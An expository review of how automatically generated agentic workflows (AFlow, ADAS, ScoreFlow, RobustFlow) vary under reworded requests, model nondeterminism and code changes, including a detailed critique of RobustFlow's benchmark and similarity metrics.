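# Robustness of Automatically Generated Agentic Workflows: How Small Changes to Requests, Operator Graphs and Code Alter the Result

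## How a model writes a workflow, and where small changes enter

An agentic workflow is a program that solves a task through several calls to language models and tools in a set order. To answer a programming question, a workflow might ask for several drafts, run them, send the failures back for repair and then return an answer, whereas a plain chatbot makes a single model call. Engineers first built such workflows by hand. More recently, researchers have used language models to design them too, so that one model writes the workflow and another (or the same one) runs it.

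Robustness here concerns whether a generated workflow and its answer stay the same when a user rewords the request, a tool returns an error, or somebody runs the same job twice. Because a model writes the workflow's program, the program can change without anyone editing it, unlike software written by a person.

### A coding workflow, drawn and written out

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The workflow below uses a model to write three drafts, picks one by vote, tests it, and repairs it if the test fails.

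```
           +--> draft 1 --+
request ---+--> draft 2 --+--> vote --> test --+-- pass --> answer
           +--> draft 3 --+                    |

+-- fail --> repair --> answer
```

The same workflow as code:

```python
async def solve(request):
    drafts = []
    for _ in range(3):
        drafts.append(await generate_code(request))
    best = await vote(request, drafts)
    result = await run_test(request, best)
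    if result.passed:
        return best
    return await repair(request, best, result.error)
```

The functions `generate_code`, `vote`, `run_test` and `repair` are operators. Operators are reusable, and most of them wrap a model call with its own prompt. The drawing is the operator graph. Its nodes are operator calls, and its arrows show which calls must come first and where each call's output goes. The nine lines of Python are the orchestration code, which calls the operators, passes data between them and controls branches and loops.

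The example shortens a workflow that *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) prints in full. Their search program found it for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In the original, the "vote" operator labels the drafts A, B and C and makes one more model call to ask for the letter of the best one. The test operator runs the program against a single public test case and lets a model rewrite a failing program up to three times before it reports failure. In the printed code, the repair prompt has a slot labelled "Error", but the test operator returns no error message, so the code fills the slot with the last rewritten program. The workflow still runs, and it returns the repaired program without testing it again.

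Zhang and colleagues chose code over a plain graph because code expresses loops and conditions directly, while a basic graph needs extra notation for them. This choice affects later comparisons between workflows, because one line with `range(3)` becomes three boxes when drawn as a graph, and two quite different scripts can produce the same graph.

### Searching for one workflow: AFlow and ADAS

AFlow uses one model, the optimiser, to write workflows and another, the executor, to run them. In the main experiments, the optimiser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the executor was GPT-4o-mini. Each model call in a workflow has four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. AFlow fixes all of these except the prompt, so it searches over prompts, operators and the code that joins them.

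Before the search starts, the program sets aside 20% of the benchmark for validation and 80% for the final test. It runs a blank template five times on the validation problems and keeps the problems whose scores vary most. It then repeats four steps for at most 20 rounds.

1. **Select a parent.** The program draws one workflow at random from the best three so far and the blank template. Workflow $i$, with score $s_i$, has the probability

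$$P(i)=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}}$$

   where $n$ is the number of candidates and $s_{\max}$ the best score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance and the second favours high scores.

2. **Edit it.** The optimiser receives the parent's code and prompts, a list of earlier edits to that parent with their successes and failures, and logs of wrong answers. It makes one modification, such as a new operator or a changed prompt.

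3. **Run it.** The executor runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems, and the program computes the mean and standard deviation of the score.

4. **Record it.** The score, the edit and whether it beat the parent go into a tree of past attempts, which later rounds consult.

The search stops early if the top workflows have not improved for several rounds. It is called Monte Carlo tree search because it builds a tree of candidates and uses random draws to decide where to extend it next.

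The random draw in step 1 depends on settings that the AFlow paper leaves unclear. The main text sets $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4, but the pseudocode in the appendix swaps them. The formula also gives no unit for the scores. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a workflow ten percentage points behind the best one gets 96% of the best one's weight in the second term if scores run from 0 to 1, but about 2% if they run from 0 to 100. Someone who rebuilds the method from the paper could easily end up with a different search.

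One published run on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K shows how the edits accumulate. Rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator, and rounds 8 and 10 improved prompts. Round 5 added a reviewing step that overwrote answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. Accuracy fell again in round 14, when the optimiser added a step to rephrase the problem and the rephrasing focused too heavily on the word "discount". On MBPP, the best workflow, the one trimmed above, appeared in round 14. AFlow's workflow reached 83.4% on the MBPP test problems, against 71.8% for a single direct call to GPT-4o-mini. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one 20-round search cost an outside team about 44 US dollars.

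AFlow built on an idea from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which lets a "meta-agent" write whole agents as code. Using a framework of under 100 lines, the meta-agent writes one Python function, `forward`, which takes the task and returns the answer. It describes a design in words, programs it, then reviews it twice for novelty. If the new agent crashes during evaluation, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to fix it. The finished agent and its score go into an archive, which the meta-agent sees when it designs the next agent.

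The archive makes each new design depend on earlier ones. In an experiment on ARC, a set of grid puzzles, GPT-4 designed agents for 25 iterations and GPT-3.5 ran them. The third iteration produced a pattern of several reasoning attempts, refinement and a final vote, which later designs kept reusing. The best agent combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well at first. If the third iteration had produced a different design, later iterations would have had different material to build on. Hu and colleagues evaluated each agent five times to average out the randomness of the models' answers, which makes each agent's score more stable but doesn't reduce the variation in which agents the search produces.

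### Training a generator to write one workflow per request

AFlow and ADAS are task-level methods, which search for one workflow for a family of tasks and run every later request through it. *ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a query-level method, in which a generator writes a new workflow for each request. In the paper's illustration, one GSM8K problem gets a workflow with one agent and another gets a workflow with five.

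The generator is a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reads the request together with a description of the available operators and writes a Python workflow. To train it, Wang and colleagues had it write eight workflows for each problem. GPT-4o-mini ran all eight, and each received a score between 0 and 1. Any two workflows with different scores form a pair, a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, and training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The standard method for this, direct preference optimization, measures how far training has moved the generator towards a workflow $y$ for a prompt $x$ as

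$$r_y=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy and $\beta$ a constant. It then minimises $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

DPO worked poorly for ScoreFlow because the scores were noisy, so a workflow could win a pair by luck. Score-DPO adds the scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ to the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma\big(s_w r_w-(1-s_l)\,r_l\big)$. It also picks training pairs with probability proportional to $(s_w-s_l)^3$, so a pair that scored 1.0 and 0.0 comes up a thousand times as often as one that scored 0.6 and 0.5. After three rounds of training, ScoreFlow averaged 85.3% on six benchmarks, against 80.6% for AFlow in the same comparison.

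Such averages are hard to compare between papers. Zhang and colleagues measured ADAS at 53.4% on MBPP, while Wang and colleagues measured it at 68.7%. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini to execute the workflows, but Zhang's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to design them, while Wang's used GPT-4o-mini. With only one score from each paper, we cannot tell how much of the 15-point gap comes from the change of designer and how much from luck in the search.

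*FlowBank* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between task-level and query-level methods using $e(\omega,q)$, the score of workflow $\omega$ on request $q$. A task-level method looks for the one workflow $\omega$ with the highest total score $\sum_q e(\omega,q)$, so a user's wording can change what happens inside the deployed workflow but not the workflow itself. A query-level method adjusts a generator $G$ to make $\sum_q e(G(q),q)$ as high as possible. Because $G$ takes the request as input, a change of wording can alter the workflow itself. Writing a workflow before running it also adds computation to every request.

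### Where the family stands in 2026

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to search offline for a small bank of complementary workflows and then let a trained selector pick one for each request. Rewording a request may then make the selector pick a different stored workflow. It can also lead to a new workflow, because the candidates for the bank include ScoreFlow itself. If ScoreFlow is included in the bank, it writes a new workflow for each request the selector sends to it.

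*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys 77 works and sorts them by when the workflow's structure becomes final. AFlow and ADAS fix the structure before deployment, while ScoreFlow fixes it after the request arrives but before execution begins. Other systems keep editing the workflow while it runs, so there is no single finished graph to inspect beforehand.

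Companies now ship query-level workflow generation. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature of its coding assistant in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents (separate model instances, each with its own job). The post's main example is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from Zig to Rust, which came to about 750,000 lines, took eleven days from first commit to merge, and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Anthropic's follow-up post, *A harness for every task* (2026), calls the generated script "custom-built for the task at hand". GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a feature that looks similar, but it presents the orchestration as something the user defines in code.

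Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes precautions against some kinds of variation. Users can read the generated script, compare it with the script from an earlier run, edit it, and save it as a command. Inside a script, calls to the clock or a random-number generator raise an error, so that a relaunched run repeats the same agent calls. When an agent in a parallel group fails permanently, the script receives an empty value in place of its result and continues. The sample script filters out these empty values, so the final report may use results from fewer agents than the script called for.

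When an interrupted run is relaunched, agents that had finished return their saved results, up to the first agent whose prompt has changed. That agent and every agent after it run again. A prompt can change because somebody edited the script or because an earlier agent returned a different result.

### Eight places for a change, and three levels to look at

In the coding workflow, a small change can enter at any of these points:

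| Where it enters | In the coding workflow | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user writes "runner-up value" for "second-largest number" | Structure if the method is query-level, otherwise execution |
| Generator's randomness | The same request, sent again, yields a workflow with no vote | Structure |
| Orchestration code | `range(3)` becomes `range(1)` | Structure |
| Operators and prompts | The repair prompt loses its instruction to keep the function's name | Structure for a swapped operator, execution for a reworded prompt |
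| Executor model | A cheaper model takes over the drafting | Execution |
| Single agent | One drafter returns plausible, wrong code | Execution |
| Input data | The file with the test case is corrupt | Execution |
| Stored workflow | Somebody alters the saved script between two runs | Structure |

Structure means the workflow as written: which operators it contains and how they connect. Execution means what happened in one run, as recorded in an execution trace, the ordered log of agents called, tools used and results returned. A repair step that is skipped because the first draft passed its test is part of the structure but does not appear in the trace. Outcome means the final answer, or its score. Yue and colleagues divide structure further into a reusable template and the "realized graph" that a particular run uses, which helps with systems that switch steps on and off for each request.

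A change at one level does not always affect the next, so workflows with different structures can produce the same result. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found that a fixed AFlow workflow could already handle a substantial fraction of the questions that ScoreFlow solved with custom-made ones. The result can also change while the structure stays the same. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the workflow that AFlow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 as executor scored 94.7% when DeepSeek ran it but 90.8% when GPT-4o-mini did. The workflow that AFlow found with GPT-4o-mini as executor scored 94.7% when GPT-4o-mini ran it.

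So a measurement at one level is weak evidence about the others. Two graphs may have a low similarity score even though the differences between them are harmless, and the program can be broken even when the graph hasn't changed.

### Why temperature zero does not mean the same answer twice

All of these comparisons face a prior difficulty: the models can vary when nothing has changed at all. A language model writes text token by token (a token is a word or part of one). At each step it assigns every candidate token $i$ a raw score $y_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities,

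$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. At temperature zero the model should therefore always pick that token, and the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested whether models give the same output each time when the temperature is zero and the random seed is fixed. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same model on the same questions. The wording of the responses was even less stable. On a task about ordering three objects, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but its full text was identical in all ten for only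 36.8%. Differences in wording that wouldn't matter to a human reader may matter in a workflow, because the next step often has to parse the text.

Individual answers can also vary between runs even when average accuracy is stable. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs on 94.5% of European history questions, while GPT-4o did so on only half of the college mathematics questions. Longer outputs were generally less stable, which is a concern for workflow generators because workflow scripts are long. These are old models, but the models themselves may not be the cause of the instability. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware, without the usual speed optimisations, it gave identical results every time.

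Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, traces the problem to the servers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time, which counts against the popular explanation that results vary because the processor's many cores might finish in a different order each time.

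A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and slightly changes the rounding. Usually the generated text stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice.

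Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After he replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 with the improved deterministic version.

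*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the token probabilities themselves vary and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors matter as well as the batch size, and models that reason at length are affected most because an early rounding difference can change the whole chain of thought that follows. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that, for AI agents, a fixed seed does not remove this variation because it controls only the random draw of tokens, not the arithmetic.

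These differences accumulate over a workflow. If each model call had a 95% chance of repeating its earlier text, independently of the others, a chain of five calls would repeat in full 77% of the time and a chain of thirty only 21% of the time. The 95% figure is only illustrative, but a longer chain is clearly less likely to repeat in full. If the token that varies is in the workflow script itself, such as the 3 in `range(3)`, the workflow's structure changes before any step has run.

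The coding workflow depends on this noise. Its loop sends the same prompt three times, and a vote then picks one of the drafts. AFlow's experiments ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, so if the model were perfectly repeatable, all three drafts would be identical and the vote would have no effect.

To tell whether changing a request altered the workflow, researchers also need to measure how often the workflow differs when the request stays the same. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this control in its tests of reworded requests, and finds that neither AFlow nor ScoreFlow reliably reproduces its own workflows even when the request is unchanged.

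## Rewording the request: the RobustFlow experiments

RobustFlow is a benchmark and a training method. Xu and colleagues built the benchmark to test whether a generator writes the same workflow when two users ask for the same thing in different words, and the training method to make that more likely. Nearly all their measurements concern the workflows' structure. They use task scores mainly to check whether the training hurts performance.

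### 1,255 requests in six wordings

The 1,255 base requests come from six datasets: MBPP and HumanEval for programming, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HotpotQA and DROP for questions about text. Each has five variants: a paraphrase, a version with added requirements, and three versions with light, moderate and heavy noise in the words. With the originals, that makes 7,530 requests. The generators wrote 31,889 workflows for them, about four per request.

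The first version of the paper prints one such cluster in full. It starts from an MBPP exercise about binary numbers:

| Variant | Wording (excerpt or summary) |
|---|---|
| Original | "check whether the two numbers differ at one bit position only or not" |
| Paraphrase | "determine if the two numbers differ at exactly one bit position" |
| Added requirements | Use a bitwise XOR, raise an error if an input is not an integer, run in constant time and space |
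| Light noise | "differ at just one bit position only, or nah" |
| Moderate noise | "they only differ at one bit posish, like, for real or nah??" |
| Heavy noise | "two numbeers differ at just one bit position or nah, ya feel?" |

All six end with the same line of code, `def differ_At_One_Bit_Pos(a,b):`, so a reader could guess the task from the function's name alone.

According to the current version of the paper, a program randomly substitutes, inserts, deletes and swaps words at a rate of 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80%, leaving the parts that are critical to the task unchanged. Changing up to four-fifths of the unprotected words this way could easily destroy the meaning. The prompts in the first version, however, instruct a language model to add slang, typos and stray punctuation, and to keep at least one clean sentence that states the task. The printed examples look like that model's output.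 The heavy example is about as easy to read as the moderate one, so "heavy noise" may be much milder than its percentage suggests, and the three levels may not be evenly spaced.

The added requirements raise a different problem, because they change the task. In the example, they prescribe a method and demand an error for bad input, neither of which was in the original request. If a generator sensibly responds by adding a validation step, its similarity score will fall. The rewriting prompts are also inconsistent. The prompt for paraphrases forbids changing "IP address" to "IPv4" because that makes the request more specific, but the model answer in the prompt for added requirements makes this same change. An analysis in the first version also suggests that added requirements change the task. Xu and colleagues turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning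 of a text, and measured how far each kind of variant moved from the original. Paraphrases moved little, noisy variants moved in many directions, and added requirements produced a large, consistent shift.

Five of the authors, who had a stake in the result, checked all the clusters by hand over two months. They assessed whether each variant kept the core objective, added no contradictory or infeasible constraints and had valid formatting. This is a looser standard than having the same meaning.

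Other teams have checked more independently whether rewording preserves meaning. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 paraphrases before any agent was run on them, without knowing which answers would favour the benchmark. After a second review of the 39 pairs on which they disagreed, 319 paraphrases (97.3%) counted as equivalent to the original. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) instead used a judge model to score samples of about 50 pairs on a five-point scale. Paraphrased queries averaged 5.00 and queries with typos 4.94. The human check is stronger evidence, because a judge model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the variants. Both results suggest that carefully made paraphrases and typos can almost always preserve a request's meaning. Of RobustFlow's five variants, the paraphrase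 is therefore the fairest test of wording alone.

### Two scores for the similarity of workflows

Xu and colleagues compare two workflows by treating the one written for the original request as the reference, $G$, and the one written for a variant as the prediction, $P$. They represent both as graphs and match the steps. They use an embedding model to represent each step's text and discard any pair of steps whose similarity falls below a threshold. An algorithm then picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity from the remaining pairs.

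The node-chain score measures whether the same steps occur in the same order. The program lists the steps of the prediction in a valid running order and writes down the position of each matched step in the reference. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of positions that keeps rising when some may be skipped. If its length is $l$ and the workflows have $|V^P|$ and $|V^G|$ steps, then

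$$P_{\text{node}}=\frac{l}{|V^P|},\qquad R_{\text{node}}=\frac{l}{|V^G|},\qquad F_{\text{node}}=\frac{2\,l}{|V^P|+|V^G|}$$

The first fraction falls when the prediction has extra steps, and the second falls when it is missing some. The third is their harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the smaller of the two.

The graph score concerns dependencies. For each workflow, the program collects every pair of steps $(u,v)$ for which the arrows lead from $u$ to $v$, directly or through other steps. With $\mathcal{R}_P$ and $\mathcal{R}_G$ for the two sets of pairs,

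$$P_{\text{graph}}=\frac{|\mathcal{R}_P\cap\mathcal{R}_G|}{|\mathcal{R}_P|},\qquad R_{\text{graph}}=\frac{|\mathcal{R}_P\cap\mathcal{R}_G|}{|\mathcal{R}_G|}$$

and $F_{\text{graph}}$ combines them in the same way as before. Because indirect paths count, replacing a direct arrow with a detour through a new step doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the reference workflow has four steps in a row, A-B-C-D, and a reworded request produces A-C-B-D. The steps of the new workflow have positions 1, 3, 2, 4 in the reference. The longest increasing subsequence has three members (1, 2, 4 or 1, 3, 4), so the node-chain score is 3/4, or 0.75. The reference has six pairs in which the second step can be reached from the first (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). The new workflow also has six, but with CB in place of BC, so five of the six match and the graph score is about 0.83.

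Now suppose the reworded request produces A-B-D, with step C missing. The three remaining steps are in order, so $P_{\text{node}}$ is 1, $R_{\text{node}}$ is 3/4, and the node-chain score is 0.86. The workflow's three pairs are all among the six reference pairs, so $P_{\text{graph}}$ is 1, $R_{\text{graph}}$ is 1/2, and the graph score is 0.67.

| Change to A-B-C-D | Node-chain score | Graph score |
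|---|---|---|
| Swap B and C | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Drop C | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Add a step at the end that matches nothing | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two scores differ on which of the first two changes is larger. Their average is 0.79 for the swap and 0.76 for the omission, nearly a tie. Suppose A drafts a program, B refines it, C tests it and D formats the answer. After the swap, the test still catches bad drafts but misses any error that the refinement introduces. Without C, nothing catches either kind of error, so the omission does more harm. If C only tidied comments, the omission would hardly matter, but it would still score 0.86 and 0.67.

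The last row follows from the definition of $\mathcal{R}_P$, which covers only matched steps, so an extra step with no counterpart does not lower the graph score. How missing steps affect the score is less clear. The formula counts all reachable pairs in the reference, which gives the 0.67 above, but the accompanying text describes comparing relations "among aligned nodes". On that reading, the pairs that involve C would not count, and a workflow without its test step would get a graph score of 1.00.

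The node-chain score comes from *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to compare generated workflows with reference workflows that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. Two steps counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.6. The paper's graph score is stricter because it uses the largest set of steps whose direct arrows are identical in both graphs. It would give 0.50 for the swap and 0.57 for the omission, reversing the order given by RobustFlow's graph score.

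### How much the workflows changed

Xu and colleagues compared AFlow, a task-level method, with three query-level methods: ScoreFlow, Flow and RobustFlow. Flow also revises its graph during a run. It has results only for the two programming datasets. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average Xu and colleagues report, and the second is the mean of all the node-chain and graph scores in the same row of their results.

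| Change to the request | AFlow | Flow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Light noise | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
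| Heavy noise | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.75 |

The two numbers differ because the printed averages cover both kinds of score in the first row but follow only the graph scores, which are usually lower, in the others. Comparing the printed averages across rows therefore exaggerates most of the drops. The lowest printed average, Flow's 0.37 under heavy noise, is 0.45 when both kinds of score are included.

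The first row is the control, in which the request is unchanged. Even here, AFlow scores 0.60 and ScoreFlow 0.81, rather than 1.00.

After subtracting each generator's own control from the recalculated figures, a paraphrase lowers AFlow's score by about 8 points, ScoreFlow's by 7 and RobustFlow's by 7, while Flow's rises by 3. So on the variant that most clearly keeps the request's meaning, RobustFlow is hardly less sensitive to wording than the other generators. Its higher score comes almost entirely from more consistent output when the request is unchanged. The subtraction is rough, since a generator that starts at 0.60 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.98. RobustFlow is less sensitive to light noise, which lowers its score by only 7 points, compared with 17 for ScoreFlow and 14 for AFlow.

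The size of RobustFlow's lead also depends on whether it is compared with the average of its rivals or the best one. The "Ratio" column in the results lists gains of 21% to 34%, which match RobustFlow's lead, in points, over the average of its three rivals. Its lead over the best rival in each condition is smaller, from 7 points (over AFlow, under heavy noise) to 25 (over Flow, under light noise). On MBPP with heavy noise, AFlow scored 0.75 and 0.84, higher than RobustFlow's 0.72 and 0.69.

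### Why AFlow recovers under heavy noise

ScoreFlow's similarity falls steadily as noise increases. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that query-level methods are sensitive to surface details of the wording. This is plausible, because odd spelling can shift the probability of a few tokens and so change the choice of operators. The effect varies a lot by dataset. Under heavy noise, ScoreFlow scored 0.81 and 0.68 on HumanEval, but only 0.37 and 0.49 on HotpotQA.

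AFlow's scores fall from 0.60 to 0.42 under light noise, then rise to 0.54 and 0.65. AFlow is a task-level method, so a reworded request produces a new workflow only if somebody runs the search again. Its scores therefore reflect both the new wording and the randomness of a new search.

Xu and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise AFlow relies less on the details of the input and falls back on a generic workflow for the type of task, such as several drafts, a vote and a test. Under light noise, they suggest, the optimiser still adapts the workflow to details that the noise has distorted.

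This could explain why heavy noise scores higher than no noise at all if the clean searches produce variations on a generic design. The score compares each workflow with one from a clean request, not with other noisy ones. A plain generic workflow would then resemble the clean workflows more than they resemble each other, just as the centre of a cluster is nearer to most of its points than they are to one another.

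The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It assumes that heavy noise hides the details of the task, yet the published example leaves them visible. Some changes in the scores are also hard to explain by wording. On MBPP, AFlow's graph score rose from 0.62 with unchanged requests to between 0.67 and 0.84 under all five perturbations, while its node-chain score fell under four of them. On MATH, its graph score fell from 0.48 to 0.11 when requirements were added. The results include no measure of spread, so it is hard to say how much of the dip and recovery is due to chance. Counting how often the generic workflow appears at each noise level would test the explanation directly.

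### Training a generator to ignore the wording

RobustFlow trains a query-level generator in two stages. The first is ordinary supervised training on FLORA-Bench, a collection of requests paired with workflows. Xu and colleagues reword each request with the same protocol as in the benchmark and give every variant the same target workflow. The model learns to predict that workflow token by token, whichever wording it receives.

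This stage can only teach workflows that are already in the collection. In the second stage, the model writes several workflows for each of the six wordings of a request, and all of them go into one pool. The program converts each script to a standardised graph, so that two scripts with different variable names but the same steps count as one candidate, and records how often each graph occurs. It then runs the candidates and scores them by task: correct answers in mathematics, tests passed in programming, overlap with the right answer in question answering. The canonical workflow for the request is the candidate with the highest value of

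$$s_q(w)+\lambda\,\frac{v_q(w)}{|\mathcal{Y}_q|}$$

where $s_q(w)$ is the task score of workflow $w$ across the wordings, $v_q(w)$ the number of times its graph occurs and $|\mathcal{Y}_q|$ the size of the pool.

Xu and colleagues describe the frequency term as a tie-breaker, but it acts as one only when $\lambda$ is small. Suppose the pool holds 24 workflows, where one graph occurs 10 times and scores 0.80, and another occurs 3 times and scores 0.85. With $\lambda=0.05$, their totals are 0.82 and 0.86, so the better-performing graph is selected. With $\lambda=0.5$, the totals are 1.01 and 0.91, so the more common graph is selected despite its lower score.

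The canonical workflow $w^+$ then serves as the winner for all six wordings, with a lower-ranked candidate $w^-$ as the loser. The loss is a variant of direct preference optimization, which ScoreFlow also adapted:

$$-\rho_q\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{M_\theta(w^+\mid q)}{M_t(w^+\mid q)}-\log\frac{M_\theta(w^-\mid q)}{M_t(w^-\mid q)}\right]\right)-\alpha\,\rho_q\,\frac{\log M_\theta(w^+\mid q)}{|w^+|}$$

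Here $M_\theta$ is the model in training and $M_t$ is the model from the previous round. The weight $\rho_q$ is larger when the winner beat the loser clearly, so doubtful pairs count for less. The second term raises the probability of the winner. Without it, training could improve the first term by making both workflows less likely, as long as the loser's probability fell faster.

ScoreFlow searches for the best workflow for each request separately, and nothing in the method favors the same workflow for two wordings of a request. RobustFlow trains the generator toward a single target workflow for all six wordings.

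An ablation on MBPP removed part of the method and trained the generator on task score alone. This generator solved 86.82% of the problems on the first attempt, with a node-chain score of 0.49 and a graph score of 0.53. The full method solved 81.90%, with scores of 0.88 and 0.85. (These last two figures match the averages of RobustFlow's MBPP scores over all six conditions, including the unchanged request.) Optimising for accuracy therefore did not make the workflows consistent, and making them consistent lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

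The ablation is better evidence for the training method than the comparison with other generators. According to the first version of the paper, RobustFlow used Qwen3-32B to generate workflows, while ScoreFlow used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and AFlow and Flow used GPT-4o-mini. A larger model might write more consistent workflows without special training. Unlike the other generators, RobustFlow was also trained on the same kinds of rewording that the benchmark tests. The paper's separate test on perturbations absent from training is fairer in this respect.

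Most of the method's extra computation happens before deployment. For each training request, the model writes several workflows for each of six wordings, and GPT-4o-mini runs them. The training used servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors. After deployment, the generator takes only the user's own wording and writes one workflow, as ScoreFlow does. This requires less computation than rewording every incoming request several times and combining the results.

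The finished RobustFlow system is less accurate than ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner, a query-level method built on a reasoning model. Averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, RobustFlow scored 87.79%, ScoreFlow 90.30% and FlowReasoner 94.71%. Most of the 6.92-point gap between RobustFlow and FlowReasoner comes from MBPP, where the difference exceeds 10 points. RobustFlow leaves about 18% of the MBPP problems unsolved, compared with about 8% for FlowReasoner, though Xu and colleagues call the trade-off modest. They tested robustness only on systems whose full code was public, which excluded FlowReasoner, so these experiments don't show whether the most accurate method is also unstable.

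AFlow, which uses one fixed workflow per benchmark, scored 88.28% in the same comparison, slightly more than RobustFlow. Writing a workflow for each request is meant to fit the workflow to that request. A generator that does this no better than a fixed workflow may have lost some of that ability in learning to be consistent. A generator that ignored the request and always wrote the same script would score 1.00 on both measures in every condition, so the similarity scores can't distinguish it from one that understands paraphrases. Comparing RobustFlow's workflows for *different* requests would separate the two cases. If they are almost as alike as its workflows for one request, the generator has mostly learned a template.

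### Consistent workflows and correct answers

In the paper, "ground truth" means the workflow for the original request, whatever its quality. A poor workflow therefore gets full marks if it recurs under every wording, while a better one that appears only for a paraphrase lowers the score. Qiao and colleagues checked their reference workflows, so a generator can't do well on their test just by producing the same workflow every time. They discarded 15% of the step lists and 30% of the graphs that GPT-4 had produced, and people then reviewed the test set. Against those references, GPT-4 averaged only 67% for step order and 52% for graphs.

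In the binary-numbers example, RobustFlow wrote a workflow for the original wording that drafts three programs, takes a vote, refines the result and tests it. If the test fails, the workflow repairs the program and tests it again. If RobustFlow's test operator works like AFlow's, the operator may fix a failing program itself, report success and return the fixed code. The workflow checks whether the test succeeded but returns the old program, so the fix would be lost.

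For the version with light noise, RobustFlow wrote a different workflow, which tests each draft before the vote and enters the fixed versions. Its final test has the same flaw as the original, but it keeps three fixes that would otherwise have been lost. This workflow has 11 steps, and the reference has 8. If all eight find a match, the node-chain score is 0.84, so the useful extra tests lower it. The graph score would be 1.00, because the three extra tests have no counterpart in the reference. Correcting the flaw would change neither score, since it alters a variable in the code but not the steps.

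Xu and colleagues describe the workflows for all six wordings as sharing an almost identical backbone, which is a fair description of the diagrams. But two of the six have two drafts instead of three, and the workflow for moderate noise responds to a failed test by writing a new program and taking another vote, while the others repair the old one. Running the test suite would show whether these differences affect the answers, but the main text reports no task accuracy under reworded requests. The accuracy table covers the two programming datasets without separating the wordings. The training procedure does compute a task score across all six wordings to choose the canonical workflow, so Xu and colleagues could have measured the effect.

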